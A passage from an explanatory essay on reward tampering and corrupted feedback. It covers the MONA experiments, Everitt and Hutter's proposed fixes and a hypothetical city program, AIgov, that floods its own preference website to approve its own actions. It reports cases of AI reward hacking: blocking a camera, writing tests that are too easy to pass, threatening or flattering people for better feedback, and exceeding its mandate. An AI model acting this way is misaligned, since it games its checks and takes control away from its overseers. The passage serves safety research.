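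In one experiment with MONA, an agent in a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then end the run. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to block the camera's view with one box so that it could push in more. With MONA, blocking the camera earned no credit for the later boxes, and the agent did not learn to do it. In another experiment, a language model wrote its own tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training encouraged the model to write tests that were too easy to pass. MONA scored the tests separately, so the model gained nothing from making them easy.

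The overseer can prevent the plan without detecting it, by not approving the step that sets it up. MONA therefore gives some protection against a robot that takes several steps to get hold of the remote control, but little against one that can grab the remote and press thumbs-up in a single step. The overseer's foresight also limits what the agent can learn to do, because the agent loses good plans whose early steps look pointless to the overseer.

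### How the repairs fare against the earlier failures

The repairs differ in how well they protect the signal, the person and what the person sees.

| Repair | Signal | Person | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation optimisation | No incentive to forge the reward | No protection by itself | No protection by itself |
| Simulation optimisation with stationary or counterfactual feedback | No incentive to forge the reward or feedback | No incentive to threaten or drug the person for better feedback | No incentive to stage a false view for better feedback |
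| Decoupled feedback | Can correct errors confined to a few situations | Helps if the person is free and sober in most situations | Helps if most views are accurate |
| Decoupled approval | Protected if tampering shifts all ratings equally | The same condition applies | The same condition applies |
| MONA | Discourages takeovers that need several steps | Discourages long campaigns of influence | Discourages staging that needs several steps |

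The robot with the vinyl records shows the difference between the top two rows. If the robot uses simulation optimisation with the dynamic method, it may still threaten its owner, because better feedback would raise later scores. With the stationary method, a forced thumbs-up doesn't change how the robot scores its plan, so the threat would be pointless.

None of these repairs helps much when the owner makes an honest mistake. If the owner praises the work that broke the vase, a predictor trained on that praise can score the work highly, just as TAMER would. A predictor trained on chatbot users' clicks can still favour flattery. Modelling what the person believed can help with the vase if the robot knows what the owner saw, but not with flattery that people knowingly prefer.

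Everitt and Hutter therefore recommend combining methods. All their designs use simulation optimisation, decoupled feedback and a person who keeps correcting the predictor. They add the stationary method if the agent ignores future changes to its goal. If the agent protects its goal, they add one of the integrated Bayesian predictor, the corruption test or the counterfactual method. They describe the remaining problems as seemingly manageable, but they haven't built any of the combined agents.

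### The city program that approves its own actions

Everitt and Hutter's example of corrupted training data is a program called AIgov, which manages water, electricity, traffic and public funding in a city called AItopia. It learns what residents want from the preferences they submit on a website. While trying out improvements to the site, it discovers that it can submit any number of preferences itself. It approves all its own actions, including this self-approval, and the residents' wishes count for less and less.

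Suppose the residents submit 10,000 preferences a day and AIgov submits 500 while testing the site. AIgov's preferences make up less than 5% of the total, but they favor testing, so the predictor scores testing a little higher and AIgov does more of it. By the time AIgov submits 90,000 preferences a day, the residents provide only a tenth of each day's preferences.

Neither simulation optimisation nor the stationary method stops this loop. Simulation optimisation gives AIgov no reason to forge its reward, and the stationary method gives it no reason to submit preferences *in order to* change the predictor, but AIgov started the loop by accident, and each day's function then favoured slightly more of the same behaviour. Decoupled approval wouldn't reliably stop it either, because the false preferences favour some actions over others.

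The counterfactual method could exclude the false preferences by using what residents would have submitted if AIgov had followed a default policy, such as running the city as the previous administration did. But it would provide little guidance on a tram line that only AIgov had proposed.

Decoupled feedback could expose the false preferences if the city also collected opinions by post and at public meetings. If only the website were corrupt, the other two sources would both contradict it. But AIgov also manages public funding, so it might close the meetings to save money. The city would then have one accurate source and one corrupt one, with no majority to show which was which.

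The city could close this loophole by giving every resident a login and one vote on each question. AIgov would still have no data on the wishes of residents who never visit the website, and it could raise its approval by spending the road budget on the streets of those who do.
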